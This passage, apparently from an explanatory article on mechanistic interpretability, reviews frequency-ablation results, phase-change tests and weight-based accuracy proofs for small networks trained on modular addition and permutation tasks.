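| Ordinary | Remove top | 83 | 44 | 19 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Remove random | 94 | 83 | 62 | 44 | 27 | 13 |
| Equal gradients | Keep top | 14 | 42 | 69 | 86 | 93 | 96 |
| Equal gradients | Keep random | 10 | 23 | 43 | 64 | 80 | 92 |
| Equal gradients | Remove top | 91 | 73 | 46 | 23 | 10 | 3 |
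| Equal gradients | Remove random | 94 | 87 | 71 | 50 | 32 | 16 |

The control is needed because removing almost any four frequencies does some damage. In the ordinary networks, removing four random frequencies lowered accuracy to 83 percent, while removing the top four lowered it to 44 percent. Removing the top frequencies did more damage than removing random ones under both learning rules, in every seed and for every number of frequencies from 2 to 14.

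With equal gradients, the networks depended on more frequencies, and removing the top four still left 73 percent of the answers correct. Yet individual neurons had cleaner spectra. On average, the strongest frequency held 88 percent of a neuron's input power, compared with 67 percent under the ordinary rule. A network can therefore need more than a few frequencies even when its neurons have clean spectra.

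Sager and colleagues also fitted the logits with waves in x + y − j, using only the training pairs. The fitted function classified every unseen pair correctly under both rules. But when fitted to all the logits, such waves explained only 57 percent of the variance under the ordinary rule and 42 percent with equal gradients. Waves that give perfect accuracy can therefore leave much of the variance unexplained. In the ordinary networks, the unexplained variation was only weakly correlated across seeds, so there is little sign of a second algorithm that they all share.

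Removing frequencies cannot show how a network combines them, since it would impair both a clock and a pizza. Sager and colleagues also measured distance irrelevance, which was at least 0.976 in every network. This rules out the pizza's logits but does not establish that the networks run a clock. When the two inputs have separate weights, different neurons' signals can be weakest at different values of x − y. The dependence on x − y can then average out without the network multiplying the two points before the ReLU. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues similarly conclude that this test and gradient symmetry mainly detect whether neurons have different phases for the two inputs.

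### Changing only the phases

A power spectrum leaves out phase, so an analyst can test its effect by changing the phases while keeping every magnitude and power share the same. For example, if the analyst adds 90 degrees to every output phase in an aligned frequency group, the group's average contribution to the correct answer's lead should fall to zero. Adding 180 degrees should make the contribution negative.

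A different change could distinguish the clock from the pizza. Each input position gets its own copy of the embedding, and then x's points are rotated forward by 90 degrees and y's points back by 90 degrees at every key frequency. The sum of the two angles stays the same, so an ideal clock would give the same answers. In a pizza, the factor cos(w(x − y)/2) becomes −sin(w(x − y)/2), which is zero when x = y. An ideal pizza would therefore lose its signal on those p inputs, and its signal would be strongest when x and y are half a cycle apart.

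No published study appears to have altered the phases in a trained network to see whether the algorithm changes too. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured phases in many networks but did not alter them. So far, the evidence that phases determine the algorithm is mostly mathematical and observational.

### Proving accuracy from the weights

A proof can cover every input and bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out. Running the network on all p² input pairs also proves its accuracy, but doesn't explain how the network works. A proof is therefore evidence for an explanation only if the explanation lets the proof use less computation than testing every input.

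Yip and colleagues use this standard. With p = 59, passing all 3,481 pairs through one of the MLP's weight matrices takes about 230 million multiplications. Their error bound needs only a short calculation for each neuron once its frequency and phases are known. But the bound covers only the error of the integral approximation for one part of ReLU. It doesn't limit the number of wrong answers, because an error smaller than the integral can still be larger than the correct answer's lead over the other answers.

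Wu and colleagues proved bounds on accuracy itself for networks trained on permutations of five objects. Their proof took about a third of the time needed to test every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. They could not obtain a useful bound from the earlier matrix or coset accounts alone, which is good evidence that their combined account captures something those accounts missed. For the other 55 percent, the proof does not show whether the explanation is wrong or the bound is too loose.
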